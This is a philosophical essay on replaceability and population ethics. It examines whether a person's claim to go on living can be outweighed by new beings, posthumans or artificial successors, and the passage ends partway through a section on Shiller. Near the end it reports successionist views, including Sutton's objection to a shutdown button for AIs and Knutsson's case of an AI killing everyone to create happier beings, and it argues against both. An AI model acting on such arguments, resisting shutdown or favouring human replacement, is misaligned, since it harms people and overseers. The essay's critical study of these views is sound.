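# Whether a person's claim to continued existence can be outweighed by a larger project or a future intelligence

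## What it means for a claim to go on living to be outweighed

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, how many there will be and how well they will live. One of its problems is replacement, in which the loss of a living person would make room for a person with a better life, a more capable intelligence or a great achievement. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these could justify the loss. Writers on artificial intelligence and human enhancement ask a larger version of the question, whether humanity should make way for minds it could build.

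In a simple hypothetical case, Ana is healthy and has 40 good years ahead of her. If she dies now, a new being will come into existence in her place and live 80 years, each as good as one of hers. There is room for only one of them, so if she lives, that being will never exist. This limit is artificial, but it is useful because it forces a choice.

Most people would grant that Ana, who is already alive, has a claim to continued existence, meaning that others have a moral reason not to end her life and, within limits, to help preserve it. An opposing reason outweighs that claim if it is stronger, even though Ana may gain nothing from it. Her claim still exists when it is outweighed. How strong the opposing reason must be depends on what her claim is based on.

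### What the claim rests on

Many philosophers start from the good that death takes away. Epicurus, in ancient Greece, held that death takes nothing from the person who dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), he reasoned that only pleasant experiences are good for us in themselves and only painful ones are bad, and that anything else is good or bad for us only by causing such experiences. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes none because the person no longer exists, so he concluded that it cannot be bad for anyone.

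The weak step is the one about causes. Someone who lies unconscious through a celebration he would have loved feels no pain, yet his unconsciousness is bad for him because he misses the joy. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, applied this thought to dying. On what philosophers now call the deprivation account, death is bad for the person who dies because of the good life it prevents. Her loss is the well-being she would have had over her whole life without this death, minus the well-being she has with it. The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 prosperous years followed by five years of suffering. Her death is bad for her because the good in those 30 years exceeds the bad. Had the 25 years been miserable, the same death could have been good for her. The years Ana has already lived count in both totals and cancel out, so her loss is 40 years' worth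 of good life.

Ana has lost nothing before she dies, and afterwards she no longer exists, so it is hard to say when she suffers the loss. One answer in the encyclopedia is that the loss does not have to occur at any particular time. That one possible life contains less good than another is timelessly true, just as 6 is always less than 7. An example from Nagel makes this easier to accept. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He does not mind his condition, but we still pity the adult he was and could have gone on being.

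Another objection is harder to answer. People who are not geniuses also have worse lives than they might have had, but few would say that this harms them. Nagel responds that a possibility can be too remote for missing it to count as a misfortune, though he does not say how remote is too remote. Ana's 40 years are clearly not too remote, since she will have them if everyone leaves her alone. It is much less clear whether it would be a misfortune for her to miss extra centuries that only a treatment not yet invented could give her.

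A loss to Ana does not by itself give anyone else a reason to act. Marquis (1989) connects the two in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, arguing that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of the activities, projects, experiences and enjoyments that would have made up their future. His application of this to abortion is controversial, but one can accept his account of killing adults without it. The account does not depend on the victim being human, so creatures from another planet with futures like ours would have the same protection. By the same reasoning, so would a digital mind with such a future (a mind that runs on a computer, whether people designed it, trained it or copied it from a brain).

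The utilitarian philosopher Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, finds an additional ground in the wish to live. A being that sees itself as existing over time can want to finish its studies, have children or simply go on living. Death thwarts those wishes, and creating somebody else with fresh wishes does not fulfil them. Marquis doubts that this fully explains why killing is wrong, because it is seriously wrong to kill people who are asleep, tired of life or suicidal, even though they seem to lack the wish. The sleeper is perhaps not a good counterexample, since people keep their wishes overnight much as they keep their knowledge of French. The suicidal teenager is a better one. Marquis also thinks that the desire account gets the explanation backwards, since we want to live because life is good. If the wish alone made an early death bad, we could remove the badness by altering the wish. He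 allows that thwarting someone's wish to live may be sufficient to make killing wrong, so long as it is not necessary.

Rights are another possible ground for the claim. If Ana has a right not to be killed, others owe it to her not to kill her, and it is up to her whether to release them from that duty. The right does not weaken as her prospects shrink. Someone with one good year left would lose a fortieth of what Ana would lose, yet most people think killing that person is just as much a violation. Marquis leaves room for something like this when he concedes that killing nursing-home residents who have no valuable future may be wrong for reasons other than the one he gives. Such rights can act as constraints, which morally forbid treating a person in a certain way even when doing so would produce more good.

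### Outweighing, offsetting and compensating

The claim that a large enough gain would "make up for" Ana's death is ambiguous. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, discusses an amputation that saves the patient's life. The years she gains compensate her for the lost limb because the gain goes to the person who bore the loss.

Singer takes an argument for eating meat from the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen. No one would breed pigs if no one ate bacon, so the people who cause one pig's death also cause the next pig to live. Singer describes the loss to the first animal as "compensated for" by the benefit to the next, but this is a loose use of the word, because the dead pig gets nothing. The second pig's life offsets the loss, meaning that a gain to another animal restores the total amount of value. The thesis that a painless killing can be offset by a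 new life at least as good as the one lost is called replaceability.

A reason can also outweigh a claim when compensation is not in question. A doctor has enough of a drug to treat either one patient who needs a large dose or five who each need a small one, and treats the five. If the doctor is right to do so, the claims of the five outweigh the claim of the one, who dies uncompensated.

The new being in Ana's case could offset her death, and the reasons for creating it could perhaps outweigh her claim, which is the point in dispute. But it cannot compensate her, because compensation has to go to the individual who suffered the loss. Ana loses part of her own life, and the 80 years that begin when her life is over belong to the new being. Making those years better or more numerous would not give her any of them.

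Nagel thinks that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person, so events after a death can apparently be good or bad for the person who died. Suppose Ana has spent her life on an unfinished piece of research and the new being completes it. That might benefit her, but in a different and much more limited way than staying alive would have. She lost the chance to go on perceiving, wanting and doing things, and nothing that happens after her death can give that back to her.

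A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human, whether or not it began as one. If Ana herself became posthuman and survived the change, the better years would be hers and could compensate her for whatever she gave up along the way, but a posthuman built from scratch after her death could not compensate her.

### What might stand against the claim

In the doctor's case, the opposing claims belong to other living people. Each of them can lose what Ana can lose, and the argument is about how to compare their claims with hers. If the doctor reasons that five claims together outweigh one, the doctor is using aggregation, which means adding up many individuals' claims or well-being and weighing the total against the claims or well-being of one or a few.

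People who do not exist yet may be in much the same position, if they will exist whatever we do. McMahan imagines a choice between letting a living person reach 80 instead of 60 and doing the same for someone who will be born later in any case. He notes that many people find the two equally good. Either choice will be worse for the person we pass over.

This is not true of the being that would replace Ana, which will exist only if we choose to create it. Nagel remarks that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for the world but was no misfortune for the children he never had, because "if there is a loss, someone must suffer it". McMahan agrees that nothing can be worse for someone who never exists, but adds that causing a person to exist can still benefit that person if the life is good, even though existing is not better for them than never having existed.

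Choices of this kind produce the non-identity problem, in which an act that determines who will exist can lead to worse lives without being worse for anyone. In another of McMahan's cases, doing an act leads to the birth of a person who will live to 80, and not doing it leads to the birth of a different person who will live to 60. The 80-year life seems the better outcome. Yet if the 60-year life comes about, it is not worse for the person who lives it, since she would otherwise not have existed, and it is not worse for anyone else.

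An impersonal reason could explain why the longer life seems better. This is a reason to add value to the world that is not owed to any particular individual. In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, Chappell (2022) uses this idea to argue that saving a life and creating one are not equivalent. He observes that paying for fertility treatment is no adequate substitute for paying for bednets that protect people from malaria. He explains that we have a weak impersonal reason to add a good life, but with an existing person we have both that reason and a reason to help her for her own sake. On this account, Ana's claim has an advantage over any single newcomer. But Chappell accepts that a vast number of weak impersonal reasons can add up to an overwhelming one. That matters if the newcomers are successors, non-human intelligences that replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life, since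 there could be a great many of them. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial successors to replace us.

An achievement such as a proof or a symphony has no well-being and cannot lose anything. When people enjoy it or live longer because of it, those benefits are theirs and belong with the claims of people. Any remaining value is the value of the work itself. Singer argues that we need some notion of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. He asks us to compare a universe without sentient life to one in which billions of people love, learn and write music as good as Mozart's. The second seems to him obviously better, although nobody in the first is missing out, and he admits that he has little to offer someone who disagrees. He also admits that it is not easy to see how to proceed when this impersonal value conflicts with the value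 of satisfying people's preferences. Someone who would give up Ana for a great work faces that conflict.

### Three routes to replacement

Replacement can come about by killing people, by not prolonging their lives, or by not having children. Writers do not always make clear which of these they are defending. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote our resources to those creatures. He has in mind artificial generations that follow human ones, or human generations that dwindle, though his argument can sound like one for killing. He rules out suicide and forcing the change on existing people.

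Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He requires that the last humans be able to live in relative comfort, so his argument doesn't support killing Ana. Someone could stretch "comparatively" to cover killing, since 40 years of one life are little compared with the good of endless generations, but that is a looser reading than Shiller's.

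The deprivation account does not by itself separate killing from not prolonging life. If others withhold a treatment that would give Ana 40 more good years, she loses as much as she would if they killed her. Anyone who thinks withholding treatment is easier to justify needs another reason, such as a right not to be killed that is stricter than any right to be helped. Shiller would probably not want to rely much on such a right, because he calls the general distinction between doing and allowing "highly suspect".

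When people decide not to have children, nobody dies early, so no one's claim to continued existence is at stake. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan describes the ordinary belief that we have no obligation to have children merely because their lives would be worth living, and the belief that people have a right to have children. An argument for phasing out human births must therefore address that right, as well as whatever living people care about in the future of humanity. Shiller concedes that reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to individuals. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do as a species, which does not imply that it is a duty.

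### How two views score the case of Ana

Suppose each good year is worth 1 unit, whoever lives it, and that Ana and the new being have equal moral status, the standing that determines how strongly a being's interests and rights bind others. Then they differ only in the number of good years and in the fact that Ana already exists.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if the sum of well-being in it is greater, whoever has that well-being. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever we choose. (Singer discusses a utilitarian relative of this under the name of the "prior existence" view.)

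| Outcome | Ana's remaining years | New being's years | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives | 40 | never exists | 40 units | worse for no one who counts |
| The swap | 0 | 80 | 80 units | worse for Ana by 40 units |

On the total view, the swap is better by 40 units. That figure includes Ana's full loss of 40 units, which is smaller than the new being's gain. If the new being had only 30 good years ahead, the swap would be worse by 10 units, and if it had 800, the swap would be better by 760. On the person-affecting view, the swap is worse however long the new life would be, because Ana still loses 40 units.

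These are rankings of outcomes, and concluding from them what anyone may do requires a further step. Someone could accept that the swap has the better outcome and still think that killing Ana to bring it about would violate her rights. The scores are also the same whether she dies by violence or from lack of treatment, since the same people live for the same number of years.

Suppose Ana lives out her 40 years and decides against having a child who would have had 80 good years, and a digital mind with 160 good years comes to exist instead. The total view favours this exchange by 80 good years. On the person-affecting view, the child and the digital mind don't count, because whether either exists depends on what we choose. The exchange is therefore worse only if it is worse for Ana or for other people whose existence does not depend on it.

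## The view that a new life can make up for a lost one

On the total view, replacing Ana with a being that has twice as many good years ahead is an improvement. Many people would reject the view for that reason alone. Philosophers who keep it usually do so because a person-affecting view has implications that are just as hard to accept in other choices.

### Why anyone accepts the total view

Singer takes his main example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman who is three months pregnant learns that her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. She could cure it by taking a pill that has no side effects. A second woman is about to stop using contraception. If she conceives within three months, her child will have the same defect and no pill will help, but if she waits, her child will not have it. The first woman doesn't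 take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Singer thinks both do equal wrong, provided that waiting would have been no harder than taking the pill.

The first woman's child would have been better off if her mother had taken the pill, but waiting would not have made the second woman's child better off, because her mother would then have had a different child. This is the non-identity problem again. If the second woman still did wrong, the reason seems to be that someone who never existed would have had a better life, and such a reason is incompatible with a person-affecting view.

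Singer finds the same problem in climate policy. Suppose we go on burning the cheapest fuel, which makes life a little better for us and our grandchildren but much worse for people several centuries from now, though their lives are still worth living. A policy this large also changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so it would not be worse for any of those later people. Yet most of us think we would have done something wrong.

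Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to knowingly conceive a child who will suffer for a year or two and then die. This child would exist only if we chose to conceive it, so anyone who condemns the choice is already counting the well-being of people whose existence depends on our choices, at least when that well-being is negative. Singer finds it difficult to explain why the bad in such a life should count if the good in a happy life does not.

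The total view covers all these cases with a single impartial rule, that a good year counts the same in any life. Singer also regards it as a great advantage that the view involves only one kind of value, because nobody then has to explain how to weigh one kind against another.

### From the total view to replaceability

The total view ranks the swap 40 units above Ana's survival, because it gives each of the new being's 80 units the same weight as each of her 40. Concluding that killing her is permissible also requires a principle about right action. Utilitarianism supplies one. As Knutsson (2019) states it in *The world destruction argument*, an act is right if and only if it results in at least as great a sum of well-being, positive minus negative, as any other available act. Under this principle, killing Ana is right if the swap is possible and no better option is available.

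The sum has to include side effects. If Ana's friends' grief comes to 5 units and her neighbours' fear to 3, the new being must have at least 48 good years, so one that only matched her would not be enough. Killing nearly always causes such harms, and they are much of the reason utilitarians oppose it in ordinary life. But the harms are finite, and they would be very small if Ana had no friends and died in secret.

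The conclusion also depends on there being no room for both Ana and the new being. If both could live, the total would be 120 units, and the same principle that permitted killing her would make it wrong.

One can resist this conclusion by appealing to Ana's rights or adopting a person-affecting view. Singer instead looked for something in Ana's loss that a new life could not restore.

Singer writes that, on the total view, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist apart from a conscious being. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* examines the charge that utilitarians must see people this way, and *Desiring Each Good* (2010) replies that utilitarians can want each person's good separately.

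### Singer's exemption for persons

Singer accepts replaceability for beings that are conscious but not aware of themselves as existing over time. He was a preference utilitarian when he developed this position, so he judged acts by how well they satisfied the preferences of everyone affected. An animal without self-awareness may want food or warmth now, but it has no wish to be alive next week. Singer imagines killing a group of such animals in their sleep and replacing them with the same number of others. He thinks that, as far as the animals' awareness goes, this is no different from the first group falling asleep and waking up, because on waking they would not have known that they had existed before.

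If only preferences mattered, there would be no objection to killing these animals, even without replacing them. McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, finds that highly implausible. Singer did too, and he added pleasure as a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. On this view, killing an animal prevents some pleasure, but another animal's pleasure can offset the loss because it does not matter whose pleasure it is.

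The same reasoning must apply to humans at a similar mental level. Singer imagines parents who have their newborn cloned so that the clone's organs will be available when the child needs them. Engineers alter the clones so that their minds never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily until someone painlessly kills them for their organs, and the proceeds pay for the next batch. A meat eater who appeals to replaceability must accept this too, unless he favours humans merely for their species. McMahan recalls that Singer received so much public abuse because he extended the argument to human fetuses and newborn infants.

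It is unclear which animals the exemption covers. One of the responses published with Singer's chapter describes a cow walking to a greener part of the pasture. Even if she has no concept of life or death, she wants something she can get only by staying alive, and killing her on the way thwarts that desire. If that is enough to make her irreplaceable, Singer's argument may apply to few conscious animals.

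Ana, who wants to go on living, clearly belongs to the protected group. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer tentatively suggested using two versions of utilitarianism, the total view for beings that lack self-awareness and the prior existence view for those that have it. Persson (1995) points out in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* that Singer later dropped this suggestion because he had come to think that preference utilitarianism distinguished the two groups sharply enough by itself.

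### Hart's objection and the moral ledger

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who reviewed the first edition, did not think that preference utilitarianism could protect anyone in this way, because it is still a theory about maximising something. Everyone agrees that the theory allows the preferences of other living people to outweigh Ana's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace hers, could not outweigh it too. The new being will want to live at least as strongly as Ana does, and its desire will be satisfied for twice as long.

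Singer replied that satisfying a preference someone already has is very different from creating a preference in order to satisfy it. Having plenty of water in the house, for example, is no reason to make yourself thirsty. He proposed thinking of each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit but adds no credit.

Suppose Ana's desire for her remaining years has a strength of 40 and the new being's desires have a strength of 80. Killing Ana leaves a debit of 40 that no one can cancel. Creating the new being adds a debit of 80, which its good life then cancels, so it contributes zero to the ledger. The swap leaves the ledger 40 worse, even if the new being's desires have a strength of 8,000.

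The ledger is also attractive because it fits how most people think about having children. It is wrong to conceive a child who will be miserable, because she would bring debits that nobody can cancel, but there is no duty to conceive a happy child, because her desires would leave no balance once satisfied. Singer thought the model could also explain the case of the two women, since each chose a child who would end up with the larger unpaid balance.

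But people do sometimes create desires on purpose, as when they take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite. Singer says they do this because the meal will be more pleasurable, and most people already want more pleasure. So for him, whether a desire is worth creating and satisfying depends on whether the whole experience is desirable. Persson says this sounds like classical utilitarianism, in which pleasure itself is the good, and finds it hard to reconcile with the ledger. Someone who is hungry and then eats well seems to end up better off than someone who was never hungry, but in the ledger they end up equally well off.

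Singer himself raised a more serious problem. A very happy child might have desires that come to 100 over her lifetime, of which 97 are satisfied. If unsatisfied desires count as a debit, she leaves a debit of 3, so it was wrong to have her. By the same reasoning, it would have been better if none of us had been born, since everybody dies with some desires unsatisfied. To avoid this conclusion, Singer again appealed to value that does not depend on preferences, arguing that the pleasure, love and knowledge in the child's life can justify creating her despite the small debit.

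### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan thinks the ledger fails before we reach that problem. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, whose satisfaction matters only if we are going to be alive anyway, and categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Ana's wish to complete her research is categorical. Singer's example of thirst makes the ledger look plausible because the desire for water is usually conditional. But when people achieve something they have cared about for years, they do not seem merely to have got back to zero.

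McMahan argues that if satisfying desires only ever cancelled debits, nothing that happened to us through our desires could be positively good for us. We each began life with no desires, so every desire we later formed would only have created a debit to cancel. One could reply, as Singer does about appetite, that new desires are good when they serve something we already want, such as a good life. McMahan thinks this reply concedes his point. On the debit view, a good life could only be one in which we satisfy the desires we already have, so it is unclear why anyone should want new ones. And if it is good for an existing person to form and fulfil new desires, it should also be good to create someone who will do so, which restores Hart's objection.

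Even with the ledger, Singer's two kinds of value lead to a dilemma. Unless he lets the happiness in a child's life outweigh her unsatisfied desires, his view implies that having children is wrong. But if happiness can outweigh unsatisfied desires, enough of it can outweigh Ana's desire to live.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose a thwarted desire counts 100 times as much as the same amount of happiness. Ana's desire for 40 more years of life then counts as 4,000 units, far more than the 80 units of happiness one new being would have. The new being's own unsatisfied desires, with a total strength of 0.3, count as 30 units against its happiness. This leaves a surplus of 50, so creating it is permissible. But 81 such beings have a combined surplus of 4,050, which is enough to outweigh Ana's 4,000 and justify replacing her.

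Giving thwarted desires more weight would protect Ana only if it also made creating new beings wrong. If thwarted desires counted 1,000 times as much as happiness, each new being's unsatisfied desires would come to 300 units against its 80 units of happiness, and it would be wrong to create even one. If the weight were low enough for a new being's happiness to exceed its unsatisfied desires, some number of new beings would always outweigh Ana. To make her completely safe, Singer would have to hold that no amount of happiness could outweigh a thwarted desire, and then nobody could justify having a child.

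One might give absolute priority only to the desire to go on living and let happiness outweigh lesser disappointments. This would not help much, because children eventually die too, and many will still want to live when they do. The philosopher Leslie Francis saw part of the problem in a response to Singer's chapter. She observed that credits elsewhere may still outweigh a debit that nobody can cancel, unless debits have a kind of absolute weight, which she thought implausible.

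McMahan offers Singer a better version of the theory, which drops the ledger and treats satisfying a preference as a positive good. It gives us a special reason to satisfy the preferences of people who exist or will exist whatever we do, and a weaker, impersonal reason to add happiness to the world. A utilitarian who accepted this version could approve of having children and would hardly ever find it right to kill one person to create another. But he would still have to accept that creating enough happy beings, even animals, could justify killing someone who strongly wants to live. McMahan, who also believes that we have a reason to create happy people, concludes that utilitarians cannot avoid this implication and that protecting persons requires constraints on killing.

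Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes them as saying that for a hedonist the distinction between beings with and without self-awareness "is not intrinsically significant". They suggest that killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because it causes more unhappiness among those close to the victim and more anxiety among people who fear the same fate. These reasons don't apply if nobody finds out, and Zuolo argues that neither preference utilitarianism nor hedonistic utilitarianism can rule out killing people in secret. He thinks the hedonistic version endorses replaceability even more clearly.

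McMahan thinks the change makes no difference, because the preference version of utilitarianism never protected persons from being replaced. That protection depends on whether a utilitarian counts the well-being of those who would not otherwise exist. A utilitarian who does not count it could reject replacement whether the good is pleasure or satisfied desire, but would then have no objection, apart from effects on others, to creating a child whose life would be nothing but misery.

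### Same-number and different-number choices

The case of the two women is the best evidence so far that creating a better-off person can matter as much as helping an existing one. Singer used it to support replaceability, but only for beings without self-awareness.

McMahan objects that each woman has one child whatever she does. Parfit called such cases same-number choices, because the same number of people exist in every possible outcome. Ana's case is a different-number choice, in which one outcome contains more people than another. This is easy to miss because only one of the two individuals is alive at a time. If someone makes the swap, both Ana, whose life was short, and the new being will have existed, whereas if Ana lives, only she will have.

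McMahan describes two choices. In the same-number choice, we can save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80, or we can cause someone who will live to 80 to be born instead of someone else who would live to 60. Each option adds 20 years of good life, and Parfit held that we have equally strong reasons to choose either. In the different-number choice, we can save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, or we can create a person who will live to 60 and would otherwise never exist, so each option adds 60 years.

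Some people agree with Parfit about the first pair. It is much harder to believe that creating a new person is just as important as saving the 20-year-old. The total view implies that the two are equally important if the years are equally good and there are no other effects. Saving the 20-year-old results in one life of 80 years, while creating the new person results in one life of 20 years and another of 60, which also add up to 80.

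A defender of the total view could say that we would save the 20-year-old because we are thinking of her grieving parents or the plans she has already begun. Those effects do add to the total on her side, but most of us would still save her if the new person's life were a few years longer, making the totals equal again. The defender then has to say that our judgment is mistaken. The example of the two women doesn't support this, since a person can believe that a mother should have the better-off child if she is going to have one, without believing that there is any reason to have a child at all. McMahan notes that Parfit never inferred such a reason from his same-number cases.

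Singer also could not consistently rely on Parfit's judgment and keep his special protection for people who want to live. Suppose we can either give an existing person a benefit she wants or arrange for a different person to be born whose life will be better by the same amount. Parfit considers the two equally important. In the theory Singer was defending, the existing person's preference should make her benefit more important.

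The miserable child and the climate case still count heavily against the view that only people who will exist anyway matter. But concluding that creating lives matters as much as saving them requires a separate argument, and the case of the two women does not provide one.

### The argument at the scale of galaxies

If good lives add up without limit, the number of lives that could exist becomes very important. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many we lose by being slow to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have only outlined so far, a civilisation could use each star's energy to run about 10⁴² computer operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and he thinks giving the simulated mind a realistic environment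 would not take much more.

Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per second available from each gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second. Dividing that by the operations per second needed to simulate one brain gives 10³⁸ digital minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious, Bostrom makes a second estimate with biological humans only. Ten billion people around each star would make a population of 10²³, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

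He assumes that these lives would be worth living, which seems to him a modest assumption about a civilisation that can settle a supercluster. He also assumes that a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are happy too, or because it comes later. These last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, if variety is part of what is good and each new billion people adds less of it, the conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good keeps increasing as people are added.

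Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first in settling space, and that speed hardly matters by comparison. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do will probably delay settlement by more than decades, so the far greater danger is that it never happens. Because one percent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of permanent failure by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

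People with a person-affecting view have less reason to be patient. When Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion people, a terrible loss but comparable to other great human tragedies. He adds that we should assign at least about a 1 percent chance to some living people surviving to enjoy a settled universe, since advances in medicine might stop ageing. Each of them might gain billions of years of experience. That would be one more reason to avoid catastrophe, but also a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age during a cautious delay will miss it.

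By the figures in Bostrom's essay, existing people count for very little on the total view, though he does not argue for killing anyone. Forty years of life for each of six billion people comes to 240 billion years. On the smaller of his two estimates, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add ten trillion lives. At 80 years each, that is 800 trillion years, more than 3,000 times as much. If killing everyone now would reliably bring settlement forward by a second, doing so would be better on the total view.

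That argument depends on the word "reliably", because by Bostrom's own exchange rate an added risk of failure of about one in 30 million billion would cancel the benefit of settling the stars one second sooner. In practice, the same huge numbers that make present people seem negligible also make it reckless to gamble with their civilisation. But this protects them only insofar as they are useful. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and that life need not be human. If successors could settle the stars more dependably than we can, the concern for safety would favour handing over to them.

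### Killing everyone to make room

Negative utilitarians hold that we should aim only to minimise suffering. In 1958, R. N. Smart objected that they would have to approve of painlessly killing everyone, since the dead do not suffer. Many who repeat this objection, known as the world destruction argument, favour traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally. Knutsson argues that they are in no position to make this objection, because traditional utilitarianism has the same kind of implication.

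Knutsson describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total future well-being will be greater, though possibly only slightly. On this view, killing everyone is right if no other act would do better. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world already contains no suffering, and a slightly larger total still makes it right to kill everyone. Dale Jamieson pointed out the problem in 1984, in a version where the replacements are merely as happy as we are, and Knutsson finds that philosophers have barely mentioned it since.

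A utilitarian might answer that such a replacement would not be so terrible. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines wiser and happier beings spreading across the sky and thinks we should step down in their favour. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing anyone to bring this about, but someone else could use his vision to do so. Knutsson responds that the killings people find easiest to accept prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone. Creating more happiness does not seem to him a sufficient reason for such a serious act.

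A traditional utilitarian would say that the missing happiness is the greater evil. Knutsson is an unusual opponent because he denies that any experience is positively good, which few readers will accept. But his objection does not depend on that claim. Someone can think happiness is very good and still think that creating slightly happier strangers is no reason to kill a whole population already living in paradise.

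Another answer is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice, because anyone who tried it would lose the cooperation of others and would probably fail. Knutsson considers an artificial intelligence that kills everyone and then creates happier beings. He allows that this might go wrong and leave no happy beings, or a vast number of suffering ones, and he thinks it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach would be better even by utilitarian standards. But he can also imagine an agent confident enough in such a system that the utilitarian calculation would favour killing everyone. This defence makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on how unreliable the technology is, so our claim to stay alive would weaken as the technology improved.

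Utilitarians such as R. M. Hare give the remaining answer, that people usually do more good by following firm moral rules than by calculating the results of each act. On this view, a person with the right character would never consider killing everyone. Knutsson replies that the best character for most of us may not be the best one for a president or a dictator, who might someday face a choice that affects vast amounts of well-being. If utilitarians should ever calculate, they should do so then. They also still judge acts by their results. They can say that we should raise people who would refuse to kill everyone, but if killing everyone would lead to more total well-being, they would have to say that the refusal was wrong.

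## The view that artificial successors may rightly take our place

Knutsson's cases involve killing everyone and starting again, but many people who welcome artificial successors imagine a gentler transition, in which humanity hands over the world much as parents leave it to their children. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in the title of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Erler (2024) writes in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both suggested that replacing human beings with artificial successors could be a desirable development. Later writers have agreed with them for quite different reasons.

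### Children, torches and descendants

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, starts from what we would owe to AIs. He asks why AIs that become smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful, if they could. In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

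If an AI really had the moral status of a child, we should be uneasy about the button. But parents who would never want such a button can still object to a grown-up child murdering them, and being cleverer or stronger does not give the child a right to do it. Sutton's remark that DNA is nothing special does not weaken Ana's claim to go on living, because her claim never depended on her DNA. Marquis's account of why killing is wrong also protects visitors from another planet, provided that they have futures like ours.

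Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more interested in what AIs might experience. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told a New York audience in September 2025 that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He wanted his listeners to consider letting AI carry the flame instead if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine.

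Faggella's picture is close to the total view, and its torch resembles Singer's image of sentient beings as receptacles. The picture gives us a reason to create new conscious minds, but no reason to let humanity die out unless there are too few resources to sustain both.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon appeals to something like cosmic evolution. He founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want to develop technology as fast as possible. Vox quotes him describing the movement as a "meta-religion" that involves faith in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. Even if the universe has such a drive, it does not follow that we should help it along. The universe is also tending toward a time when every star has burned out, and no one thinks we should try to hasten that.

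In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason based on kinship. He claims that evolved things are wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier thing caused it to. DNA is only one way to cause that resemblance. He says human evolution has been mostly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, with people shaping the behaviour of others who need not be their relatives.

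Hanson accepts the odd results of this definition. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, their movements count as your descendants, but they have little value because they share very little with you and soon stop. The similar novels that a novel inspires are more valuable descendants. The descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will probably meet these standards well, since they are already absorbing as much of our culture as they can.

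One of Hanson's readers objected that he had not explained why we should care about descendants in this sense. People care about their children because of instinct and tradition, and calling something else a descendant does not transfer that concern to it. Hanson's definition does show that a being without human DNA could carry on much of what we are, which might matter to someone who hopes that our music or mathematics will survive. But Hanson also counts harm to other descendants against a lineage. Our human grandchildren are descendants too, so AIs that took their place would do badly by that standard.

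### Shiller's two assumptions

Shiller's case for replacement is easier to test than any of these because he states his assumptions. The first is that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. Such minds could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and appreciate a mathematical proof.

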